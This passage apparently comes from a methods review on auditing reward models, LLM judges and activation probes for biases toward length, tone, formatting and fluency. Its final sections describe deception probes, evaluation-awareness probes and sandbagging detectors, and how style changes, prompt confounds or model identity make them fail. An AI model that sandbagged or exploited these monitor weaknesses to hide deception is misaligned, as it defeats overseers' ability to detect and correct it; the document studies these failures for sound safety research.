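Conflicts between style and preference also occur in ordinary conversations. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) collected such cases from Chatbot Arena's human comparisons and tested five reward models on them. A 1.7-billion-parameter model from the newer Skywork series agreed with people only 22.9% of the time, although it had scored 60.0% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons. An older model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 20.3%. The test deliberately selects cases where people went against the usual pattern, so even a reward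 model that had learned the right average weight for style would lose accuracy on them. The fair comparison is with accuracy on a matching set where style and preference agree.

### Tone

For tone, Fein and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from four datasets covering maths, reasoning and general knowledge. They compared a direct statement of each answer with the same answer after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". With C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for added uncertainty, they wanted rewards in this order:

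r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I).

A reward model may score a hedged correct answer below a direct one, since the direct answer is more useful. But it must still score the hedged correct answer above a wrong answer, and it must score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged than when it is direct.

When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa, whose accuracy was already low, to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer higher than a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. It scored a hedged wrong answer higher than the same answer stated directly 0.7% of the time.

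On the maths questions, the four newer reward models preferred the direct version to the hedged one at least 99% of the time, whether or not they had ranked the answers correctly. If the penalty for hedging reflected misplaced doubt about a right answer, it should have been weaker on the questions they ranked wrongly. AllenAI-Llama-8B fitted that explanation better on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers. It preferred the direct version of the correct answer 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 23.5% of the time when it hadn't. The penalty therefore depends on the subject as well as the model, and a test on one dataset could miss it.

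The test puts a single hedging phrase at the start of a very short answer. The same phrase might affect the score less in a long response, and a specific warning about one doubtful step might even raise it.

There is less evidence on warmth. Sun and colleagues added politeness markers to wrong answers, and the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. This effect is much smaller than the one for hedging, but the markers were minor and they tested only one reward model.

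### Fluency

Perplexity is an awkward measure of fluency for an audit. Some text is predictable to every language model, and a reward model may favour it because it is clear. Fein and colleagues therefore measured how predictable a response is to one language model compared with others. For a model m, they computed the average log-probability per byte of text:

sₘ(y | x) = (1 / bytes(y)) Σₜ log Pₘ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

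Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes models with different tokenisers comparable. They then subtracted the median for the rest of a panel of ten language models:

Δsₘ(x, y) = sₘ(y | x) − median over p ≠ m of sₚ(y | x).

Suppose a response scores −0.50 under one model and −0.60, −0.65 and −0.70 under three others. The median of the other three scores is −0.65, so Δs is +0.15. The response is especially typical of the first model's style, regardless of how predictable it is in general.

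The researchers calculated Δs for 4,800 responses written by 24 language models, and correlated it with the scores from each of five reward models. The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12, depending on the reward model. A correlation of 0.1 means that style in this sense typically accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings. For individual language models, the absolute correlation was sometimes above 0.2. The largest was 0.37, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's rewards and how typical the text was of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which accounts for about 14% of the variation.

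These results give only limited support to the idea that a reward model favours text familiar from its own pretraining. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B is built on Qwen3-0.6B, but its correlation with that model's style was slightly negative, at −0.05. Skywork-Llama-8B favoured text typical of its own base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a correlation of 0.19, but its correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was higher, at 0.25. All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including DeBERTa, which has a quite different base. This could be because the preference data contained text of that kind. It could also be because responses that resemble a capable model's output may be better, an explanation that subtracting the panel median doesn't rule out.

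### Correlations across prompts and within them

The style correlations above pool responses to many prompts, and audits often treat length the same way. Pooling can give the wrong answer. Take two invented prompts with two responses each:

| Prompt | Response | Words | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do the train tickets cost? | A | 20 | 2 |
| What do the train tickets cost? | B | 40 | 1 |
| How do railways set their fares? | C | 200 | 6 |
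| How do railways set their fares? | D | 220 | 5 |

Within each prompt, the shorter response has the higher reward, so the correlation between length and reward is −1, and best-of-N sampling would pick A and C. Across all four rows, the correlation is 0.94, which could be mistaken for a severe preference for long answers.

The law of total covariance explains the disagreement. With L for length, R for reward and x for the prompt,

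Cov(L, R) = E[Cov(L, R | x)] + Cov(E[L | x], E[R | x]).

The first term, the average covariance within prompts, is −5 here. The second, the covariance between the prompts' average lengths and average rewards, is 180. The pooled covariance is their sum, 175, so the differences between prompts far outweigh the within-prompt covariance, which is what matters for selection.

For a reward model trained on comparisons, the second term includes the arbitrary offsets between prompts. Subtracting 4 from both rewards for the second prompt would leave every preference unchanged and the within-prompt correlation at −1, but it would lower the pooled correlation from 0.94 to −0.11.

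The same disagreement appears in real reward models. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, Fein and colleagues found a pooled correlation of 0.37 between length and reward for AllenAI-Llama-8B. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the model's average correlation among 64 responses to the same prompt was −0.06. These figures come from different datasets and use different correlation coefficients, so part of the gap may have other causes. The AlpacaEval responses alone give a cleaner comparison. The absolute correlation there, averaged over the five reward models, was 0.316 when pooled and 0.10 within prompts. Calibrating the scores reduced the pooled figure to 0.037 but left the within-prompt figure at about 0.12, so the pooled figure is also a poor guide to whether a correction has worked.

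The within-prompt correlation reflects only the lengths that a language model happens to produce. On GSM8K, among 64 ordinary attempts at each problem, AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation between length and reward was just 0.03. Yet its accuracy fell by 25 points when the correct solution was padded to nearly three times its length. Ordinary attempts may rarely contain that much padding, or longer attempts may more often be correct, which would offset a penalty for length. The low correlation suggests that length has little influence on which of those 64 attempts the reward model selects, but length could matter more for a language model whose training has taught it to write differently.

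## Testing an LLM judge

The rewriting test used on reward models also works on LLM judges. The tester rewrites many answers, changing one surface cue and keeping the content the same, and then averages the change in the judge's score.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, ran this test on a large scale. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, 4,500 in all, and had six language models write the original answers. They rewrote each answer with seven kinds of cue, each in a favourable and an adverse version, which gave 31,500 rewrites in each direction. Seven judges graded the answers from 1 to 10. The paper is mainly about how the cues change the judges' activations, but the scores are informative on their own.

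One question describes a man lying on soft moss and looking up at trees, and asks where he is. The original answer picks option B because moss and trees are typically found in a forest, and all the rewritten versions also pick B. The longer version opens with "Looking carefully at the passage" and adds similar filler. The shorter version cuts the reasoning to a few clipped sentences. An emotional version includes complaints about "wretched, damp moss".

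Adverse cues lowered every judge's scores, by an average of 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Cohen's d, which divides the average change by the standard deviation of the scores, ranged from about −0.35 to −0.65. Favourable cues raised scores by only 0.02 points for GPT-4.1 and by at most 0.24, for Llama-3.1-8B. These averages leave out two favourable cues that lowered scores. Including them reduces Llama-3.1-8B's average gain to 0.07.

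A lack of room at the top of the scale doesn't explain the asymmetry, because the original answers averaged between 5.3 and 5.7 under a strict grading prompt. Under a more lenient prompt, GPT-4.1's average rose to about 8.5, and the adverse cues lowered its scores by 0.75 points, twice as much as under the strict prompt. The size of a measured bias therefore depends on the prompt's wording as well as the judge.

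### Cues in the writing itself

Four of the seven cues are notes about who wrote the answer, which model produced it, whether anyone revised it, or what share of earlier reviewers liked it. Only the other three are features of the writing. The notes caused most of the drop in scores. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adverse notes lowered scores by 0.86 points on average, compared with 0.49 for the three writing cues. The headline figures therefore overstate how much style matters.

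The table gives the average change in Llama-3.1-8B's score for the three writing cues, and the benchmarks where the adverse version did the least and the most harm.

| Cue | Favourable version | Adverse version | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer: +0.16 | Shorter: −0.60 | −0.39 (GSM8K) | −0.82 (GPQA) |
| Tone | Scholarly: +0.17 | Emotional: −0.07 | −0.04 (GSM8K, BBQ) | −0.11 (TruthfulQA) |
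| Citations | Reference added: +0.02 | Marked as unsupported: −0.79 | −0.32 (SocialMaze) | −1.25 (PubMedQA) |

The asymmetry doesn't hold for all three, since scholarly wording helped more than emotional wording hurt. The two citation edits also aren't equally strong. The favourable one inserts a plausible reference, while the adverse one scatters "[citation needed]" through the text and adds a note that no source supports the claims. A gentler adverse edit might have had a smaller effect.

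The length result is the most useful for an audit. Llama-3.1-8B raised its scores only slightly for added filler but lowered them by more than half a point for a shorter version of the same reasoning. A tester who only padded answers, as Fein and colleagues did for reward models, would have missed most of the effect of length.

Length mattered least on GSM8K's school maths problems, where padding added only 0.04 points, and on SocialMaze's social reasoning puzzles. It mattered most on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Differences of less than about 0.15 between benchmarks could be noise, so the order of the benchmarks in the middle means little. A small effect in maths doesn't make a judge reliable there, because style can still decide the verdict when the judge misses a mistake, as it can with reward models.

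### From changed scores to wrong verdicts

Xu and colleagues measured only sensitivity. Zhou and colleagues used a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench to measure how often a cue makes a judge choose the worse answer. They took pairs of responses in which people had preferred one, then had a language model remove the cue from the preferred response and add it to the other. The table shows the percentage of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after this edit, and each judge's accuracy on the unedited pairs across the whole benchmark.

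| Judge | Accuracy | Length | Formatting | Assertiveness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 10.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

Emotional tone was the least harmful cue for all six judges, and it also had a small effect in the previous test. Length was the most harmful cue for five of them, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was twice as vulnerable to formatting as to length. The formatting edits changed 20.4% of the correct verdicts of the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B, about the same share as for Claude, so neither reward models nor LLM judges are clearly safer against formatting.

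Some of these changes reflect instability rather than bias. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude's verdicts changed from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, which is much clearer evidence that the cues shifted verdicts in one direction.

### Formatting and fluency

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the effect of formatting alone by giving judges the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge preferred Markdown minus the share where it preferred prose, with ties counting for neither. It was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only +0.10 for GPT-4o.

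The length of an answer can change how formatting affects a judge's choice. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, put a Markdown bullet in front of one of two copies of a correct answer and asked judges which copy was more faithful to its source. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the bulleted copy 24% of the time for English answers of one or two words, 43% for Turkish answers of similar length, and 81% for Turkish answers of at least 16 words. GLM-5.2's rate fell from about 90% on short answers to 65% on long ones. An auditor who tested only short answers would have concluded that DeepSeek-V4-Flash is biased against Markdown.

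Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never chose the bulleted copy, whatever the length. But Ballı always showed the two copies in the same order, so the judge may have been choosing by position rather than formatting.

Fluency is the least tested of the four surface features. None of the benchmarks above varies fluency alone, but the scholarly rewrites by Xu and colleagues offer indirect evidence. They replaced plain words with unusual ones, such as "taxonomically associated with a forest biome". This probably made the text less predictable, yet Llama-3.1-8B scored it slightly higher. That seems to count against the theory that judges simply prefer familiar text, although technical vocabulary may also make an answer look expert. A direct test would need paraphrases with different perplexity but the same length, tone and claims.

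### Whether better judges are less biased

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that bias shrinks with capability. It tests judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 response pairs in which the worse response is often superficially appealing, and pads responses with a fixed, harmless string of text. Measured verbosity bias fell from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small judge, to about 0.13 for the MiniMax M2 series, the strongest judges in the comparison.

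This comparison probably overstates how much capability helps. On the unpadded pairs, Qwen3-1.7B picked the better response only 46.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and swapping the order of the responses changed 32% of its verdicts. Some of its apparent verbosity bias may come from the same instability. The padding was also generic, so a capable judge could recognise it as filler more easily than padding written for the question. Yang and colleagues describe the link between capability and bias as an association on one dataset.

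Xu and colleagues found a similar but less steep trend. Adverse cues lowered scores by 0.85 to 0.94 points with the three smallest judges, which have 8 to 14 billion parameters, and by 0.36 to 0.69 points with the other four. The paper describes this pattern inconsistently. According to its main text, the effect does not track model size, but according to an appendix, it roughly tracks capability. The numbers fit the appendix better, but they combine the effects of style with those of notes about source and popularity.

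Other tests find no such trend:

- Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote the response that a judge had rejected to make it wordier. In pairwise comparison, this reversed 31.0% of verdicts for a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge and 39.0% for a 70-billion one. For two Qwen judges of 3 and 72 billion parameters, the figures were 35.5% and 35.2%.
- Soumik had judges compare answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added little except filler. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the longer version more than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did, with scores of +0.40 and +0.24. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12 and GPT-4o −0.04, but with only 50 pairs neither value is distinguishable from zero.
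- In JudgeBiasBench, o4-mini was more accurate than Kimi K2 on the unedited pairs, but length overturned its correct verdicts more than twice as often.

Soumik's second test compared complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so the judges that favoured filler in the first test could still recognise missing content.

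Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reliability without Validity*, which tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, and there was no sign that better judges had smaller correlations.

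This is weak evidence that length bias has disappeared, because a judge can be biased even when the correlation across unedited answers is near zero. The values are also oddly small, since with this many pairs, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 even for an unbiased judge. Judges that see the same pairs will make similar errors, but 21 values this close to zero may still partly reflect how the researchers calculated them. Norman and colleagues limit their conclusion to one set of grading instructions.

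The tests suggest that very weak judges are easy to sway and that greater capability helps most against obvious padding. Among capable judges, accuracy poorly predicts the size or even the direction of the bias, so a developer who upgrades a judge needs to repeat the audit.

### When the rewrite changes more than style

The test depends on the content staying the same, which is hard to guarantee when a language model does the rewriting. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each edited pair again and discarded those where its choice didn't match the original human preference. They began with 500 pairs for each bias and kept 291 for length and 304 for formatting. Not all of the discarded pairs were bad rewrites, since Gemini would have disagreed with people on some of the originals too, but a loss of around 40% is large enough to make skipping this check risky.

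The filter can also introduce bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for Markdown among Soumik's five judges. If good formatting misled it into choosing the worse response, the filter discarded the pair, even though the benchmark needs such pairs to measure formatting bias. JudgeBiasBench may therefore understate that bias.

To check their rewrites, Xu and colleagues had graduate students compare 250 pairs for each cue on a scale where 3 meant equal quality. The average ratings for overall quality were 2.94 for length, 2.97 for tone and 2.96 for citations, which is good evidence against large changes in quality. But the length average combines both directions, so a small loss in the shortened answers could offset a small gain in the lengthened ones. The students also saw both versions side by side and could tell that little had changed, whereas the judge received only one at a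 time.

The judge may not have seen the question either. The paper describes a prompt with both the question and the answer, but the prompts it prints contain only the answer. Without the question, an answer that restates the situation is easier to understand than a short one that doesn't. If the printed prompts were the ones used, part of the penalty for short answers may be reasonable.

A judge can be right to change its score when an answer is reworded, even if the factual claim stays the same. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes instructions for rewriting a wrong answer as a statement of absolute certainty, with phrases like "It is an indisputable fact that". Presenting a false claim as beyond dispute is arguably worse than stating it plainly. A careful judge might therefore lower its score, so only an increase would be clear evidence of bias.

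Faulty test items can produce a convincing but false result about a judge. Ballı had a language model write wrong answers in Turkish, but a setting meant for one-word verdicts cut them off after five tokens. As a result, GLM-5.2 appeared 32 points less accurate in Turkish than in English. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and a controlled experiment seemed to explain it. Fixing the setting eliminated the gap.

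Ballı found the fault by reading about twenty of the generated answers. If a fault affects a fraction p of items, the chance that a random sample of n items contains at least one faulty item is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Reading 13 items gives a 99% chance of seeing a fault that affects 30% of them, but a fault that affects 10% requires reading 44 for the same chance. Checking that each item is long enough, and that the right and wrong answers differ, takes almost no effort.

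### Grading one answer or comparing two

Rewriting a response's style can sway a judge much more in pairwise comparison than when the judge scores each response separately. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote responses to be assertive, wordy or flattering, and found that about 35% of preferences reversed in pairwise comparison, against 9% with separate scoring. They also gave judges pairs in which both responses followed all the formatting instructions, and told them to assess nothing else. The separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but in pairwise comparison the judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though they were allowed to.

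When two answers are equally good, a pairwise judge tends to pick a winner anyway, and a surface cue or chance can easily decide which. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored two responses separately, and the scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10 on average, respectively. Both judges still picked winners when they compared the responses, and often picked a different one when they repeated the comparison. A tester should therefore run the unedited pairs twice, measure how often the verdict changes, and subtract that rate from the rate of changed verdicts after rewriting.

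Single-answer grading isn't necessarily less biased, though. A grade can stay the same because the judge ignores the cue or because the scale is too coarse to show the effect, as with the GPT-5 grades that Landesberg studied. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), making a recording louder left one speech judge's scores unchanged, but the same judge preferred the louder recording 59.1% of the time in pairwise comparison. An audit should use the format that the developer will use, because a judge whose single-answer grades rarely change may still be biased in pairwise comparison.

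Pairwise tests also have to show each pair in both orders. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when they repeated a test, but chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. In Soumik's length test, the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, and an earlier analysis that tracked position instead of length gave misleading results.

### People as the yardstick

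Many audits measure a judge's quality by its agreement with people. Soumik had two annotators choose between Markdown and plain prose on 30 pairs. The annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap suggests that formatting influences these judges more than it influences people, but the sample is too small to show whether people prefer Markdown at all.

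When a judge assesses correctness, agreement with people can be the wrong goal. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more errors in assertive answers, so a judge that agreed with them perfectly would miss those errors too. An audit can avoid this shared bias where a program can check the answer. Tripathi and colleagues did this for formatting instructions, using simple text checks to establish whether each response had the required paragraphs and keywords. No such check exists for open-ended writing, so an audit can only report how far the judge's preferences differ from those of a particular group of people.

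## Testing an activation probe

A tester can check an activation probe by rewriting responses, as with a reward model or a judge, but most of a probe's confounds enter earlier, through its labels. People can't tell whether a model is being deceptive by looking at its activations, the way they can tell which of two answers is better by reading them, so developers usually label each example by the condition that produced it. They instruct a model to be honest in half of the examples and deceptive in the other half, or take the two classes from different datasets or different models. The classes then also differ in every other way that the prompts, datasets or models do, and a linear probe can reach a low training error by using any of these differences.

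Activations contain information about a text's surface features, including its wording. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) estimates how much of an answer's wording remains in the activations that a probe typically uses. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a regression from the activation at the answer's last token recovered the wording with an R² of 0.086, where 1 would be perfect. Averaging the activations over all the answer's tokens, known as mean pooling, raised this to 0.191, while the probe's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. Mean pooling, which did well in McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, may therefore give a probe more surface information.

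The prompt that creates the training labels can matter more than any other choice in building a probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each training example put a factual statement after an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and the instruction determined the label. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked on separate deception datasets, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the choice of factual statements. The researchers conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive, but probes that merely responded to the instructions' wording would also depend heavily on it, so this analysis can't distinguish between the two explanations.

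### When the label and the source coincide

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model represents different types of reasoning differently. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction, which means inferring the best explanation. A linear probe on layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A second probe, trained to identify the benchmark, also reached 100%.

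The researchers then used a regression to predict each activation from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They subtracted the predictions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, when guessing would give 33.3%, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI. Each label matches exactly one benchmark, so removing the differences between benchmarks also removes the differences between labels. Suppose one number in the activation marked deduction perfectly, with 1 for every deductive question and 0 for the rest. The regression would predict it exactly from the benchmark, and subtracting the prediction would leave 0 for every question.

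The same holds for any difference between class averages. Regressing on the benchmark subtracts each benchmark's average activation, so all three classes end up with the same average. If balanced classes have equal averages, logistic regression fits its training data best with all its weights at zero, which amounts to guessing. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks its predictions slightly, but the effect is nearly the same. Their procedure would have produced chance accuracy whether or not Qwen3-14B represents types of reasoning, so the experiment shows only that this dataset can't identify such a representation.

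Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the benchmark may have removed real signal, and suggest removing only option count and length. That would be better, but option count would still perfectly identify one of the three classes, because αNLI is the only benchmark with two options. They also propose using several types of reasoning from one benchmark, which would be a sounder design.

Their other evidence doesn't depend on the regression, but it is weak. It comes from a test that added the difference between two classes' average activations to the model's activations as it answered. This corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions. With at most 15 questions, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

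The paper's reported accuracy of 33.3% for a classifier that used only the number of options also looks wrong. It should have been 66.7%. The classifier could get 500 of the 750 questions right by labeling every two-option question αNLI, which is correct for all 250, and every four-option question LogiQA, which is correct for another 250. Always choosing the same class would score 33.3%, so the fit probably failed.

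Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a better design, varying format and label separately to test probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. These probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and user chats, which also differ in layout. Devbunova matched the two sets for length, trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had another model rewrite the user chats as benchmark-style questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten chats as evaluations, but none of the conversational test prompts. Rewriting the chats in a formal academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect.

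A second probe, trained on all four combinations of format and context, misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten chats. Devbunova takes this as evidence that the probe learned the difference between evaluation and deployment. But all the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats, and all the evaluation prompts came from other datasets, so the probe could have learned what ShareGPT users ask about instead. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as an evaluation, although those prompts are meant for testing models.

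A detector can also learn to recognize which model wrote a text instead of whether the text is deceptive. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Their detector caught 89% of deceptive responses when the data mixed several models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive responses came from the same model. It also separated one model's honest responses from another's, which a deception detector should not do.

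The probes used text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text, instead of the internal activations of the model that wrote it. Activation probes could have the same problem if a developer collects honest text from one model and deceptive text from another, then runs both through a third to obtain activations. Sandbagging can still be detected, since another method that checked a model's consistency across contexts caught 67% of cases with a 5% false alarm rate.

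### Lie detectors under a shared prompt

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of lie detectors in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. Three language models answered 1,486 factual yes-or-no questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a citizen of Orwell's Oceania. For example, when asked whether a film crew staged the 1969 Moon landing, the models answered no as the assistant and yes as a conspiracy theorist. The first author checked the answers by hand, which left 8,916 responses.

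They then tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so all the true answers came after the assistant prompt and all the false ones after a role-play prompt. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the prompt. In the second test, both the true and the false answer followed the same role-play prompt. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rank the false answer as more honest.

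| Probe | Contrast used in training | Own prompts | Shared prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | The same statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Zou RepE | Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | Characters who answer honestly or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 |
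| Cooney Did-You-Lie | Honest and deceptive answers, each followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Cundy DolusChat | Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| MacDiarmid Contrast Pair | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 |

The Did-You-Lie probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when the true and false answers shared a prompt, so it ranked the false answer as more honest about two thirds of the time. The DolusChat probe's score barely changed. Its training data paired honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt, so the prompt alone could not predict the label.

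Inserting an answer that the model would not have given in that role might itself disturb a probe, so von Klinski and colleagues also put both answers after the assistant prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.991 there, and seven of the nine probes did better than under the role-play prompt, so inserted text alone can't explain the drop.

Whether the drop is an error depends on what counts as a lie. A model playing a conspiracy theorist contradicts the character's beliefs if it says the Moon landing was real, and an actor who recites false lines isn't lying in the usual sense. Von Klinski and colleagues judge lies against what the model says in its ordinary assistant role, because a false answer can harm users whatever role the model is playing. That standard is reasonable for a safety monitor, but some of these probes' developers may have intended a different one.

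### Truth against likelihood, format and belief

Under a shared role-play prompt, the true answer is also less likely and breaks the instruction to stay in character, so a probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting one of these other properties. To separate the possibilities, von Klinski and colleagues built three more datasets, each pairing false answers with a cue that usually accompanies true ones.

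- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, a wrong answer is far more likely than a correct one.
- **Format compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer is "(13)" and the wrong one is "[11]". Other examples require round brackets and put the correct answer in square ones.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so.

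A low score on such a test doesn't mean that a probe has no information about truth. Suppose that a probe's score is

s = aT + bC + noise,

where T is 1 for a true answer, C is 1 for an answer with the cue, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. If g is the average gap in score between true and false answers, AUROC = Φ(g/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The gap is a + b when the cue accompanies truth, a when both answers have the cue, and a − b when it accompanies falsehood.

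| Invented probe | Cue accompanies truth | Cue on both answers | Cue accompanies falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly truth (a = 2, b = 1) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Mostly the cue (a = 1, b = 2) | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The two probes look identical on ordinary data. When the cue is reversed, the second probe falls below chance, even though it carries some information about truth. The first probe still beats chance even though the cue affects it too, so passing this test shows only that truth influences a probe more than a cue of that strength does.

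The actual results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Probe | Likelihood | Format compliance | Persona belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | 0.982 | 0.070 | 0.621 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.791 |
| Zou RepE | 0.588 | 0.069 | 1.000 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.399 | 0.170 | 0.747 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | 0.720 | 0.393 | 0.640 |
| Cooney Did-You-Lie | 1.000 | 0.141 | 0.993 |
| Cundy DolusChat | 0.639 | 0.032 | 1.000 |
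| MacDiarmid Contrast Pair | 0.791 | 0.046 | 1.000 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description | 0.643 | 0.956 | 0.000 |

The likelihood column is the closest to a test of fluency, in the sense of predictable text. Three probes were almost unaffected and only one fell below chance. The rest scored between 0.588 and 0.791, so likelihood probably influences their scores without fully determining them. With 100 true and 100 false answers, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so 0.588 is barely distinguishable from chance. Because the answers are all "Yes" or "No", the test doesn't show how a probe responds to polished or clumsy prose.

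The probes did much worse with format compliance, and eight of the nine scored below 0.4. The ninth, Self-Description, scored 0.956, but this doesn't show that it is robust, because it had ranked ordinary answers backwards. A simple preference for one shape of bracket is unlikely to explain the results, because some examples require square brackets and others require round ones. The probes seem to track whether an answer obeys its formatting instruction, whereas a reward model's preference for bold text doesn't depend on any instruction.

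An answer in the wrong brackets is also less likely, so this test could have been a second test of likelihood. That explanation doesn't work for Did-You-Lie and Marks/Bürger Lie, because both scored 1.000 when only likelihood opposed truth.

The persona-belief test concerns what a character thinks, which isn't a surface feature. A low score on it may indicate a serious fault in a lie detector, but correcting for format or fluency would not fix that fault. An audit should therefore report this result separately.

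A probe's results on one model do not reliably predict its results on another. With the same training data, the DolusChat probe scored 0.032 for format compliance on Llama 3.3 70B, 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.355 on Gemma 4 31B. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all three tests with scores of at least 0.990, but its score fell from 1.000 to 0.171 when both answers shared a role-play prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues, whose own retrained probe did well throughout, infer that there are other, unidentified confounds. Passing every test for known cues is not enough if a probe still fails the shared-prompt test.

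### Changes of style

None of those tests varies tone. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and changed the style of the text in eight ways. AUROC was at least 0.998 on the original style but collapsed under the changes. Adding varied styles to the training data brought it back to 0.979–0.983 on styles the probes had not seen.

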